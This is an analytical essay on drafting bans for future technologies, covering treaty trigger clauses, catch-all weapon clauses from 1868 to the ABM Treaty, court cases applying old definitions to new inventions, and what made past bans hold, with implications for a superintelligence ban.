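A treaty with a trigger needs to name who decides when the trigger has been met. Under the seabed mining rules, Nauru could set a deadline on its own, and its request forced a divided council to negotiate. Under the Moon Agreement, a state that thinks the time has come must first persuade half the other parties. Letting one state decide has a drawback, though. Nauru sponsored a company that stood to profit, and a state in that position will act when it suits the company. An independent technical panel could make the decision with less of a conflict of interest, provided that its finding obliged the parties to meet.

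The event that triggers negotiations must be something outsiders can observe. A licence application or the launch of a spacecraft carrying mining equipment has a date, whereas "about to become feasible" is a forecast, and such forecasts were wrong about the Moon and have often been wrong about AI. The event must also come early enough. The law of the sea conference took nine years to produce a treaty, so starting talks two years before mining begins is probably too late, while starting them at the first laboratory test would have diplomats discussing something that may never happen. Drafters can avoid this judgement by setting a date instead. The American seabed act of 1980 barred commercial mining before 1988 to give the treaty talks time to finish, but by 1988 no company was ready to mine and the international rules were still unsettled.

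The default rule matters most because it determines who gains from delay. A state with mining technology gains from prolonging the talks if mining may go ahead in the meantime, as Owen read the Moon Agreement, while opponents of mining gain if it must wait. The Antarctic default is clear and favours restraint, which is appropriate for irreversible harm. The seabed default is unclear, so neither the companies nor the governments that wanted a moratorium could be sure what would happen after the deadline.

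Even a good default rule binds only the states inside the treaty. The Metals Company could seek permission from the United States to mine the seabed because the United States had not joined the Law of the Sea Convention, and Saudi Arabia could leave the Moon Agreement by giving a year's notice. The Antarctic protocol made leaving harder. A state that wants to withdraw because of the mining ban must first win a vote at a review conference to change the ban. If the change has not taken effect after three years, the state can then give two years' notice.

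## Clauses written for weapons nobody had invented

The parties to the Moon Agreement postponed their rules on mining until mining was close. A catch-all clause, by contrast, is meant to cover a new invention as soon as somebody builds it, if it resembles what the ban already names. Legislatures put such clauses into criminal statutes, where a judge decides whether the resemblance is close enough. Treaty parties usually have no judge, so they have to agree among themselves, often after one of them has started to want the new weapon.

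### The 400-gram line

In 1863 Russian engineers built a small exploding bullet for use against ammunition wagons. By 1867 they had modified it to explode in soft tissue as well, and Tsar Alexander II called for an agreement to renounce it. Sixteen states sent delegates to St Petersburg in 1868. *Old Laws, New Bullets* (Trobec, 2026) describes how Britain resisted any broader rule on new weapons, arguing that it was unwise to regulate inventions nobody could foresee. The Swedish delegation agreed that "one cannot prejudge the progress of science".

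The delegates therefore wrote a narrow ban. In wars among themselves, the parties renounced any projectile "of a weight below 400 grammes" that was explosive or carried inflammable material. The 400-gram limit was an arbitrary line between rifle bullets, which usually hit one person, and artillery shells, which can hit many.

For everything else, the parties reserved the right to reach a further understanding "whenever a precise proposition shall be drawn up in view of future improvements" in weapons, according to the ICRC's text of the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*. The declaration would cover no new weapon until somebody had described it and the others had accepted the description. This requirement largely met the British objection.

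Six years later, at a conference in Brussels, Sweden proposed extending the promise to soft lead bullets, which spread on impact and made wounds much like those from exploding ones. Most armies then fired soft lead bullets, and the other governments refused because switching to harder metal would have cost too much.

Smokeless powder, which armies adopted late in the nineteenth century, drove bullets so fast that they needed a metal jacket, and jacketed bullets generally kept their shape in the body. British soldiers in India complained that the new bullet passed straight through attackers without stopping them, so in 1895 the arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, altered it to expand. The Swiss and Dutch delegations raised the matter at The Hague in 1899, although expanding bullets were not on the agenda, as Trobec notes. By then a ban would have disadvantaged almost no one but the British.

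The parties to the resulting declaration agreed not to use bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body". *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets* (Coupland and Loye, 2003) gives the full wording, which includes the example of bullets with a hard envelope that leaves part of the core bare or has cuts in it. Because the words "such as" introduce this example, the ban also covers bullets that expand or flatten easily by means nobody had thought of in 1899.

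The declaration's ban on expanding bullets does not cover a fully jacketed bullet that tumbles inside the body, which can do comparable damage without expanding. Coupland and Loye knew of no proven violation in more than a century, but they concluded that following the declaration's strict wording does not always prevent very large wounds. According to Small Arms Defense Journal, an American delegate, Captain William Crozier, had proposed prohibiting bullets designed to cause superfluous injury, whatever their construction. His version would have covered a bullet designed to tumble, but an accuser would have had to show what the designers intended. Under the adopted wording, a laboratory can fire the bullet into gelatine and see whether it expands. Only Britain and the United States voted against the declaration. Britain joined in 1907, and the United States never has.

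The 400-gram limit fared worse, because nobody in 1868 had expected armies to need small explosive rounds against aircraft and lightly armoured vehicles. Draft rules on air warfare, written in 1922 and 1923, already allowed explosive projectiles fired by or against aircraft, even for parties to the declaration. Watts recounts that states later deployed exploding 12.7-millimetre rounds, which weigh far less than 400 grams, and argued that these were lawful because they were designed for use against equipment. Infantry also fire 40-millimetre grenades at people, and few governments have protested.

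Lawyers now mostly read the old rule as a ban on bullets meant to explode inside a human body. Some would go further and make design purpose the test, as in the laser protocol. The parties had used a measurable quantity as a proxy for what they objected to, and when the two no longer matched, states interpreted the rule by the original objection.

### "Other new methods of a similar nature"

The 1899 conference also produced a clear early example of a catch-all clause. In the ICRC's text of the *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years*, the parties agreed not to launch projectiles and explosives "from balloons, or by other new methods of a similar nature". Some delegates expected steerable airships that could aim accurately to arrive soon, so they limited the ban to five years. It ran from 4 September 1900 to 4 September 1905, according to the Dutch government's treaty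 database entry *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*.

The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, while the clause was still in force. Like a balloon, an aeroplane could carry a bomb over its target, but delegates had objected to balloons mainly because nobody could aim from one. An aeroplane with a good bombsight would therefore fall outside the clause if the relevant similarity was inaccuracy, but inside it if the relevant similarity was height. The declaration did not specify which similarity counted, and the question never arose because no party bombed anyone from the air before the declaration expired.

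The governments that cared most about aircraft evidently did not want to find out. The 1907 renewal kept the same catch-all wording and ran, according to the FCDO's *Declaration prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1910), until "the close of the Third Peace Conference". France, Germany and Italy opposed the renewal. Britain had refused the 1899 ban but supported this one, having begun to worry that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy. The First World War prevented the third conference, so the renewal has technically never expired. It has had no practical effect, because it binds its parties only in wars where every belligerent has joined. (Some scholars argue that even lapsed rules like these made later ones easier to write.)

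The wording was probably good enough to cover bombers. The trouble was that this became obvious at the same time as their usefulness.

### Comparable to the atomic bomb

In 1948 the United Nations Commission for Conventional Armaments needed to define which weapons it should leave alone, because it dealt with ordinary weapons while another commission handled atomic ones. According to TIME's *Armaments*, an American adviser, Franklin Lindsay, proposed defining the excluded weapons as any invention that could kill people and wreck property as widely as a natural disaster or an epidemic.

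The commission preferred a list with a catch-all. Its definition of weapons of mass destruction, quoted in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990), covers atomic explosives, weapons that use radioactive material, and lethal chemical or biological weapons. It also covers any future weapon with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb or the others on the list.

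This is more precise than "similar nature" because it specifies how the new weapon must resemble the old ones. It is still hard to apply, because an atomic bomb can destroy a city while a single chemical shell may kill a handful of people, so a future weapon might be comparable to one but not the other. Drafters who use a comparison need to choose a single benchmark or state a minimum. The commission could leave this open because it was only dividing up work, and nobody would break the law by misjudging the comparison.

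One item on the list, the radiological weapon, was speculative. It would scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and a later United Nations account describes such weapons as "not known to exist as yet".

The phrase then entered binding law in Article IV of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which forbids parties to put "nuclear weapons or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" into orbit. The treaty does not define the term, but the usual view is that it keeps its 1948 meaning. A 1985 thesis quoted in *weapon of mass destruction / WMD / conventional weapon* argued that the concept is "not a static one" and that a weapon's effect should decide whether it belongs in the category.

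Military writers have discussed for decades a satellite that would drop heavy tungsten rods on targets below. A nine-tonne rod arriving at ten times the speed of sound would release about as much energy as 12 tonnes of TNT, against roughly 15,000 for the Hiroshima bomb. One rod is clearly not a weapon of mass destruction, so the treaty does not stop a state from orbiting it. A thousand satellites carrying ten rods each would come closer to being one, at 120,000 tonnes, but their owner would argue that each rod is a separate conventional weapon. The treaty has no procedure for settling that dispute.

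### The Soviet proposal of 1975

The Soviet Union tried to turn the catch-all into a separate treaty. On 23 September 1975 its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, sent the General Assembly a draft agreement, which the United Nations' *Request for the Inclusion of an Additional Item in the Agenda* (1975) reproduces. Parties would agree not to develop or manufacture new types of weapons of mass destruction or new systems of such weapons. Gromyko warned that scientists could now produce weapons "even more dangerous than nuclear weapons".

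The draft left its definition of the banned weapons unfinished. It said that new types "shall include", followed only by a note in brackets, "to be specified through negotiations on the subject". If new areas of weapons development emerged later, the parties would negotiate to extend the ban to them. Another article protected peaceful research. A party that suspected a violation could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

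In December the Assembly asked the disarmament committee in Geneva to work out a text with the help of experts. Western governments, led by the United States and Britain, doubted that anyone could. They argued that diplomats could define a weapon only once somebody had identified it, and that without a definition no one could verify compliance. An inspector looking for an unspecified weapon would not know which laboratory to enter or what to look for. A vague ban might also cast suspicion on ordinary physics, or raise doubts about whether existing treaties already covered new germs and poisons. The Western governments preferred to negotiate a separate agreement on each new weapon as it emerged.

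The Soviet side reasonably replied that by the time a weapon is specific enough to define, laboratories have worked on it for years, some ministry has a budget for it and the other side has begun to copy it, as had happened with nuclear weapons. It argued that a general ban would at least establish that such research was illegitimate, and negotiators could add details as knowledge improved. The Biological Weapons Convention, then three years old, covered germs that nobody had yet made.

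But the convention's drafters knew what a germ was, even though they did not know which germs scientists would make, and they could ask whether a government had a peaceful reason to hold one. The Soviet draft covered any "new type" of mass-destruction weapon, which could work by any physical effect. Its drafters knew only how much damage such a weapon would do, and nobody can observe that in a half-built device.

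In 1977 the Soviet Union revised its draft, adopting the 1948 definition and adding examples, including weapons that would injure people with particle beams, very low-frequency sound or electromagnetic radiation. This was a concession, but Western delegates did not accept that most of these were close to becoming weapons of mass destruction. The General Assembly reaffirmed the 1948 definition that year, which both sides could support because it committed them to nothing new.

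The Western method was then tried on radiological weapons, which were already identified, simple to describe and of little military interest. In 1979 the two superpowers submitted joint proposals for banning them, but the talks stalled. Sweden and others wanted the treaty to also prohibit attacks on nuclear power stations, which they considered the more likely way to spread radiation over a country, and some governments saw little point in banning a weapon nobody wanted. No treaty has been agreed, though the subject remains on the Geneva conference's agenda and the General Assembly still passes resolutions on new weapons of mass destruction every few years.

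Neither side's approach produced a ban. The Western governments were right that the 1975 draft could not be verified, but a precise description was not enough either.

### One missile treaty, two readings

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range nuclear missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union reasoned that if either could shoot down the other's missiles, it might be tempted to strike first, and the other would build more missiles to compensate. In 1972 these defences consisted of interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, but both governments knew that lasers might one day do the same job.

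Article II of the ABM Treaty defines an ABM system by its function, as a system "to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory", then describes it as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Article V bars the parties from developing, testing or deploying ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile platforms on land. The parties could test fixed land-based systems at agreed ranges and deploy a limited number.

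The remaining piece is Agreed Statement D, an understanding recorded alongside the treaty. The text published by the Federation of American Scientists opens with the aim of ensuring "fulfillment of the obligation not to deploy ABM systems" except as Article III allows. If systems "based on other physical principles" appeared, with components that could replace interceptors, launchers or radars, specific limits on them would be subject to discussion and agreement. Soviet negotiators had at first resisted limits on systems that nobody could describe. Four years later, Western governments made much the same objection to the Soviet draft on new weapons.

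For thirteen years this wording caused little trouble. In 1983 President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defence that included lasers and other weapons in space. Harbour's *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* recounts that on 6 October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty permitted the development and testing of defences based on new physical concepts. The next day Paul Nitze, who had helped to negotiate the treaty, pointed out to McFarlane in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* that the government had until then told Congress and its allies the opposite.

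Applied to a laser that could destroy missiles, the two readings differ on only one point.

| Activity | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research | Allowed | Allowed |
| Testing at a fixed site on land | Allowed | Allowed |
| Testing in space | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Deployment | Forbidden without further agreement | Forbidden without further agreement |

The new programme would eventually need to run tests in space. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* defended the broad reading as legally correct and added that it would make the research faster and cheaper.

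Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the definition in Article II covered only the three components it named, so the ban in Article V did not reach lasers and only Statement D governed them. Statement D restricts deployment and does not mention testing. The main point, stated in the findings of *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987), is that Statement D would be superfluous if Article II already covered future systems. Lawyers generally assume that drafters include each provision for a reason.

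Defenders of the narrow reading used the same assumption against their opponents. They argued that if Article II covered only the three components, the word "currently" would serve no purpose, and that Statement D would not begin by referring to an obligation not to deploy unless that obligation already applied to future systems. In their view, Statement D was still needed because Article III allowed each side a small number of fixed defences, and without the statement a government might have claimed that it could install lasers there.

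Each reading makes some of the words redundant or nearly so, which is the main reason careful lawyers could disagree. The drafters had covered future inventions in both a functional definition and a separate statement, without saying how the two fitted together. They had also set a default rule for deployment but not for testing. One more sentence in Statement D, confirming that Article V applied to systems of every kind, would have prevented the dispute.

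Sofaer relied heavily on the secret negotiating record, in which he saw American delegates asking for a ban on future systems and the Soviet side declining to give a clear one. Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, began with what senators had heard before they approved the treaty. In three speeches in March 1987, he showed that officials had told the Senate in 1972 that it barred the development of space-based lasers. Senator James Buckley had voted against the treaty partly for that reason. Nunn also found that both governments had since acted consistently with the narrow reading. He had read the secret record too, and although he found some ambiguity in it, he concluded that the Soviet side had accepted the ban.

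Nunn had the better case. Under the broad reading, the opening words of Statement D would refer to an obligation that did not exist, and a president who tells the Senate what a treaty means can hardly announce a different meaning after the Senate has consented. Even so, the negotiators themselves disagreed. Nitze came to accept Sofaer's reading, while Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, rejected it.

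According to an American official's summary in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, the Soviet Union took yet another position, arguing that the treaty permitted only the systems defined in Article II and prohibited all others. Sofaer had also treated Article II as a closed list, but he concluded that Article V did not restrict anything outside it. The two governments therefore drew opposite conclusions from the same list about whether unlisted inventions were lawful, which is the question a catch-all clause is meant to settle.

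### How the dispute ended

Congress and allies protested, and within days of McFarlane's announcement the administration said it would keep the research within the narrow reading, though it called the broad one "fully justified". In late 1987 Congress used the defence budget to block tests that went beyond the narrow reading. The Clinton administration formally returned to that reading in 1993. By then the dispute had hurt wider arms talks. The PIR Center's *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2021), a Russian account, blames missile defence for the failure to reach agreements at the summits of 1985 and 1986.

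When Nitze met John Rhinelander, the delegation's former legal adviser, they agreed that the real issue was what counted as a component, not whether to read the treaty broadly or narrowly, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Under either reading, somebody had to decide when a laser in a laboratory became part of an ABM system. In another U.S. State Department document, officials wondered whether an ordinary missile carrying a new kind of sensor became a new kind of component. Some proposed an interpretation "broader than the broad interpretation".

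Nitze described a solution he had discussed with the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov. The two sides would list the known technologies, such as lasers and particle beams, and set a level of capability for each, above which a device would count as a component. The treaty already treated radars this way, with an agreed threshold of three million watt-square metres for average power multiplied by antenna area. The Federation of American Scientists also argued in 1987 that the treaty needed periodic updating to keep up with the technology.

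The parties eventually used numbers to address a different gap. Article II covers defences against "strategic" missiles but does not explain how these differ from shorter-range ones. Agreements signed in 1997 exempted systems with interceptors slower than three kilometres per second, provided nobody tested them against targets faster than five kilometres per second or with ranges above 3,500 kilometres. For faster interceptors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, each country still had to judge its own compliance. The agreements never took effect. The treaty allowed either side to leave on six months' notice, and the United States withdrew in June 2002, after which its compliance no longer depended on what "currently" meant.

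## How courts apply an old definition to a new invention

The Reagan-era dispute over the word "currently" in the ABM Treaty lasted eight years, and no court ever ruled on it, because states mostly interpret treaties for themselves. But the people most likely to break a ban on superintelligence work for companies, and treaties bind governments, so each government would need its own law. A judge would eventually have to decide whether a particular machine fell within that law's definition.

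Some judges interpret a law by its purpose, working out what problem the legislature was trying to solve and applying the law to a new invention that poses the same problem. Others interpret it strictly in favour of the accused, taking the words as an ordinary person would understand them and acquitting if real doubt remains. American lawyers call this strict approach the rule of lenity. The same judge may use different approaches in different cases.

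### An embryo made without fertilisation

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 required scientists to obtain a licence before creating human embryos outside the body, and made some work on them a crime. It defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", because fertilisation was then the only way to make one. Scientists later developed cell nuclear replacement, the cloning method that produced Dolly the sheep. This method replaces the nucleus of an egg with one from a body cell, without sperm.

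In January 2001 Parliament approved regulations that brought research on cloned embryos under the 1990 Act. Bruno Quintavalle, a campaigner for the Pro-Life Alliance, argued in court that a cloned embryo did not meet the Act's definition of an embryo, so the regulator had no power to license one. On 15 November Mr Justice Crane agreed, because the definition required fertilisation and none had taken place.

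The victory was awkward for opponents of cloning because, as Klotzko's *A Cloning Emergency in Britain* explained, none of the Act's provisions now applied to cloned embryos, neither the licensing rules nor the prohibitions. The regulator could no longer prevent someone from trying to produce a cloned baby. The government rushed a bill through Parliament in two weeks, finishing on 29 November according to Hansard (2001), the official record of debates. The Human Reproductive Cloning Act banned placing in a woman any human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". It did not define cloning, and its wording also covered methods nobody had yet invented. Cloning for research stayed unregulated until 18 January 2002, when the Court of Appeal unanimously overturned Crane's ruling, as a minister reported in Hansard's *Cloned embryos*.

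In March 2003 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, also decided that the Act covered cloned embryos. According to the case summary *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, the judges read "where fertilisation is complete" as fixing when protection began, not which embryos the Act protected. Lord Bingham said that an Act about dogs could never apply to cats, but could apply to animals that people came to regard as dogs only after Parliament had passed it. He then used two tests from an earlier case: whether the new thing belonged to "the same genus of facts" as those Parliament had in mind, and whether Parliament had a clear purpose that the courts could fulfil only by extending the Act. Cloned embryos passed both. Lord Millett, quoted in Fleischer's *‘No nameless horrors’* (2024), observed that they differed from other embryos only in how scientists made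 them.

Kelly argues in *Applying Laws Across Time* (2024) that the judges rewrote the Act, because the meaning of "fertilisation" had not changed since 1990 and a cloned embryo is not fertilised. Lord Steyn suggested that the court could either read extra words into the phrase about fertilisation or treat it as a mere illustration. He preferred the second option because it required "no verbal manipulation", but Kelly replies that ignoring words alters a law as much as adding them does. Kelly is right about the language, but the drafters knew of only one way to make an embryo and so had no reason to exclude others. Parliament accepted the result in 2008 and removed the reference to fertilisation from the main definition. According to *Explanatory Notes Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* (2008), this brought the term up to date with newer technologies.

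It is hard to predict when judges will stretch a law in this way. The two tests came from a 1981 case about an abortion law that allowed only doctors to terminate a pregnancy. Nurses had since begun to carry out a new drug-based method under doctors' supervision. Of the nine judges who heard the case across three courts, five thought the nurses were acting unlawfully, but the nurses won because three of the other four formed the majority in the House of Lords. Lord Wilberforce, who wrote the tests, dissented and called the majority's reading "rewriting". In 2023 the UK Supreme Court applied the same tests to a tax exemption for newspapers and decided that it did not cover digital editions.

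### An aeroplane that was not a vehicle

In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the conviction of a man sentenced to three years in prison and a $2,000 fine for moving a stolen aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma. The National Motor Vehicle Theft Act of 1919 covered cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane is self-propelled and does not run on rails, and the lower courts had upheld the conviction.

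The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes conceded that "vehicle" could include something that flies, but said that in everyday speech the word brought to mind something that moves on land, as did every example in the statute's list. He accepted that thieves rarely study a statute before stealing, but wrote that the law should still give "fair warning" in language ordinary people understand. He added that courts should not extend a criminal law just because "a similar policy applies", or because the legislature would probably have chosen broader words if it had thought of the case.

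Holmes's approach would have excluded the cloned embryo because it was never fertilised. The Lords' approach would probably have left McBoyle's conviction in place, because a thief can take a stolen aeroplane out of a state's reach even more easily than a stolen car.

The facts also explain part of the difference. Holmes pointed out that aeroplanes were well known in 1919, when Congress passed the Act without mentioning them, so he was dealing with an omission more than a new invention. Congress added aircraft to the Act in 1945. McBoyle also faced prison for something he had already done, whereas nobody was on trial in Quintavalle, which settled what a regulator could do in future.

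British judges have occasionally stretched criminal laws too. In 1997 the House of Lords upheld the convictions of two men whose stalking had caused their victims anxiety and depression. They were charged with causing "bodily harm" under an 1861 Act, written when people did not think of mental illness as bodily. The judges interpreted the phrase in the light of modern medicine.

### When a criminal law is too vague to enforce

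American courts can also strike down a criminal law for vagueness. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking away anyone's liberty without due process of law. Courts have long held that a criminal law breaches this guarantee if it is too vague to tell ordinary people what it punishes, or so lacking in standards that it invites arbitrary enforcement.

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this doctrine to a catch-all clause. Samuel Johnson had pleaded guilty to possessing a firearm as a convicted felon, which normally carried up to 10 years in prison. The Armed Career Criminal Act set a minimum of 15 years for anyone with three earlier convictions for a "violent felony". The Act defined that term to include burglary, arson, extortion, crimes involving explosives, and any other crime whose conduct presented "a serious potential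 risk of physical injury". Prosecutors counted Johnson's earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun as a violent felony under that last clause.

Under the Court's earlier decisions, judges had to consider the typical version of a crime and ignore what the defendant had done. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for six of the nine justices, thought this left them guessing. In a case about attempted burglary, the justices behind one opinion had imagined a homeowner giving chase and a violent encounter, while those behind another had imagined somebody shouting "Who's there?" from a window and the burglar running away. The clause gave no way to choose between these versions. It also set no standard for how much risk was enough, and the four named crimes were a poor guide because their risks varied so widely. The Court had failed to find a workable test in four earlier cases, and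 this time it declared the clause void.

The government argued that the clause obviously covered some crimes, but Scalia answered that this could not save a vague law. The Court had once struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, although $1,000 for a pound of sugar would plainly have been unreasonable. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought a law was void only if it was vague in every application, and he would have upheld the clause by applying it to the defendant's actual conduct. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed that Johnson's sentence could not stand but questioned whether the vagueness doctrine had a proper basis in the Constitution, so a future court might narrow the doctrine.

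Any American law that imprisons people for building superintelligence would have to pass this test. That matters for bills such as the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which attaches penalties to its definition. Supporters of a ban could not defend a vague definition by saying that it obviously covers a machine that outthinks all of humanity. The defendants would be people with borderline systems, and they would ask how they were supposed to know that the law covered them.

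A definition based on degree would not automatically fail, however. Scalia wrote that the Court did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a phrase like "substantial risk" to what someone actually did. If prosecutors could test a finished system, a jury could decide whether it greatly exceeded human abilities, much as juries now decide whether a driver was reckless.

A ban on development has to apply before the system is finished, so a court might have to judge a half-trained model by what it would have become and how dangerous that would have been. This is uncomfortably close to the imagined burglary, although prosecutors would at least have a real model and the developer's records to show the jury. The safest definition for a criminal trial therefore describes something the accused had already done or built. Lists of examples also need care. Scalia remarked that "shades of red"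 is clear alone but becomes confusing at the end of a list that includes light pink, maroon and navy blue.

A broader definition does not solve the problem. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel 2025) examined 100 official definitions of AI from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used definitions that would cover a sundial, and another third had no definition. A law that broad may be clear, but nobody would enforce it as written, so prosecutors would choose whom to charge.

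### Giving warning in advance

One remedy is to require proof of intent or knowledge. Since 1986 American law has treated a new drug as illegal if its chemical structure and effects are "substantially similar" to those of certain banned drugs, and sellers can go to prison. In McFadden v. United States, decided eight days before Johnson, the Supreme Court reviewed the conviction of a man who had sold "bath salts", a type of synthetic stimulant. It held that prosecutors must prove the seller knew that the law controlled his product, or knew the features that made it similar to a banned drug. The Court added that this requirement eases concerns about vagueness.

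Requiring proof of knowledge may let careless people go free. A developer who expected an ordinary model but ended up with a superintelligent one would not have known that he was breaking the law. Legislators could instead punish recklessness, meaning that the developer knew of a substantial risk and ignored it, but then a jury would have to estimate the risk.

Licensing lets companies and officials argue about what a definition covers earlier and with less at stake. The crime is working without a licence, and a company that the definition covers by mistake has to fill in forms instead of facing prison. In 1982 the Supreme Court upheld an Illinois village's rule that shops needed a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It explained that courts tolerate looser wording in laws with civil penalties and in rules for businesses, which can plan ahead and ask officials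 what a rule means.

An advance ruling gives a formal answer to that kind of question. Australia's embryo law in effect provides for one, and it was tested when scientists learned to make embryo-like structures from reprogrammed adult cells. According to *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research*, the law covers embryos made by fertilisation or by "any other process" that starts organised development with the potential to reach a certain stage. Australian researchers reported their models to the licensing committee, which halted further experiments in June 2020. *Three-Dimensional Models of Implantation Using Human Stem Cells* recounts that the committee decided the models were legally embryos and, in October 2022, issued a licence allowing up to 117,010 of them. The researchers waited more than two years, but they got an answer without a trial.

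Legislatures can also let a minister or agency update the definition by regulation, which can apply only from the day it takes effect. A court's ruling normally applies to past conduct as well, so if the nurses had lost in 1981, thousands of them would have been guilty of crimes committed over most of a decade. In the United States, courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes in 2024, so Congress would have to explicitly grant the power to update a definition.

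Britain's embryo law lets a minister extend the word "embryo" to new things "in the light of developments in science or medicine" (Jackson 2024, *Regulating embryo models in the UK*). The regulator provisionally assumed that the stem-cell models were not embryos, so researchers could grow them for as long as they liked. No minister had used the power to change this. One probable reason is that the regulator cannot apply lighter rules to some embryos than to others, so extending the word would immediately have put every laboratory working on the models under the full licensing regime.

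## Whether good wording explains which bans held

A ban can hold for reasons unrelated to its wording. The Antarctic mining ban is clearly worded, but it also forbids something that would lose money. Crediting the drafters would require showing that a worse text would have led to a worse result, and nobody can run that experiment. Scholars can only compare bans that held with bans that did not and look for other differences.

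Watts, whose history covers weapons from the crossbow to cluster munitions, complained in 2015 that no theory explained why some weapons rules succeed while others, for apparently similar technologies, fail. To explain the difference, he classes weapons as "regulation-tolerant" or "regulation-resistant" by their effectiveness, novelty, deployment, disruptiveness, notoriety and compatibility with medical care, but not by how clearly the rules are drafted.

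In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth reviewed past successes and failures and concluded that arms control has to be both desirable and feasible. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value, weighed against how horrible people think it is. Feasibility depends on such things as how clear the line is between what is banned and what is allowed, whether states can check on one another, and how many of them have to cooperate.

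### Five explanations

According to the argument from low military value, governments give up only weapons they do not expect to need, so the bans that held did so because they covered weapons of little use. The record offers support for this. Washington had decided that germ weapons had limited tactical use before it backed the Biological Weapons Convention, and few armies wanted a laser that only blinded people. But governments disagree about a weapon's value and change their minds. The Soviet Union put tens of thousands of people to work on the germ weapons that Washington had dismissed. The argument also becomes circular if the only evidence that a weapon had little value is that armies gave it up.

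An argument from **special horror** assumes that some injuries, such as blindness, disgust people more than others, so a government suffers politically for inflicting them. But an unbuilt weapon has no victims. At The Hague in 1899, the American delegate Alfred Mahan refused to ban gas shells, partly because nobody had made any and so nobody could prove them inhumane. He added that people always call new weapons barbarous and armies adopt them anyway. By 1915, gas was in general use, and its effects were horrible.

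A ban should be easier to keep when **few states can build the weapon**, because each additional one is another that the others have to trust. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty depended on only two governments complying. Yet the ban on expanding bullets has held even though any arsenal could have made them.

The argument from **ease of checking** assumes that a state will keep a promise only while it can tell whether others are keeping theirs. The missile treaty fits well. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one, and in 1989 Moscow admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. The Soviet germ programme, which satellites could not identify, was a far larger breach and lasted longer. But use is much easier to check than possession, and the ban on using gas still failed in the First World War, when everyone could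 see the attacks.

Finally, clear wording might matter because each side in a war holds back as long as the other does, so both need to recognize the same limit. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining in war, made the best-known version of this argument in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He wrote that a rule of no gas at all is simple, whereas a rule allowing some gas raises questions about how much, where and in what circumstances.

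Better wording in the 1899 declaration on gas would have deprived Germany of an excuse, but it probably would not have stopped Germany from using gas in the First World War. The declaration covered only projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread harmful gases. In April 1915 German troops at Ypres released chlorine from thousands of cylinders, which the declaration did not cover because they were not projectiles. But within about a year armies on both sides were firing shells filled with lethal gas, which it plainly did cover.

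Watts has better evidence that wording matters. The laws of war contain general principles, such as the rule against unnecessary suffering, that apply to every weapon without a new treaty. Nearly every government accepts them, but he finds that their vagueness has greatly limited what they restrain. Their wording has also shifted by accident. An 1874 text condemned weapons "calculated to cause" unnecessary suffering, which suggests the designer intended the suffering. The English translation of the 1899 rules changed this to "of a nature to cause", although the drafters worked largely from the older text.

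### Nine bans compared

In the table below, "yes" means that a condition thought to favour restraint was present.

| Ban | What happened | Low value | Special horror | Few capable states | Easy to check | Clear wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive bullets, 1868 | Mostly held for bullets aimed at people; gave way for use against equipment | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bombs from balloons, 1899 | Expired; renewal had no effect | At first | No | At first | Yes | No |
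| Gas shells, 1899 | Collapsed in the First World War | At first | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Held in war | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Massive Soviet breach; most others complied | Disputed | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Missile defences, 1972 | Lasted 30 years; United States withdrew | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Not for new types |
| Environmental modification, 1977 | No proven breach; hardly tested | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
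| Antarctic mining, 1991 | Held; hardly tested | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Held so far | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Low military value best fits the pattern of which bans held. Both bans that collapsed or lapsed early covered something that armies had thought marginal and later wanted. Clear wording also fits fairly well, since the three bans with the clearest texts have all mostly held. But those three also forbid things that outsiders can easily see and that no government badly needed, which may also explain why they held. The missile treaty lasted three decades even though its two parties disagreed about how it applied to lasers.

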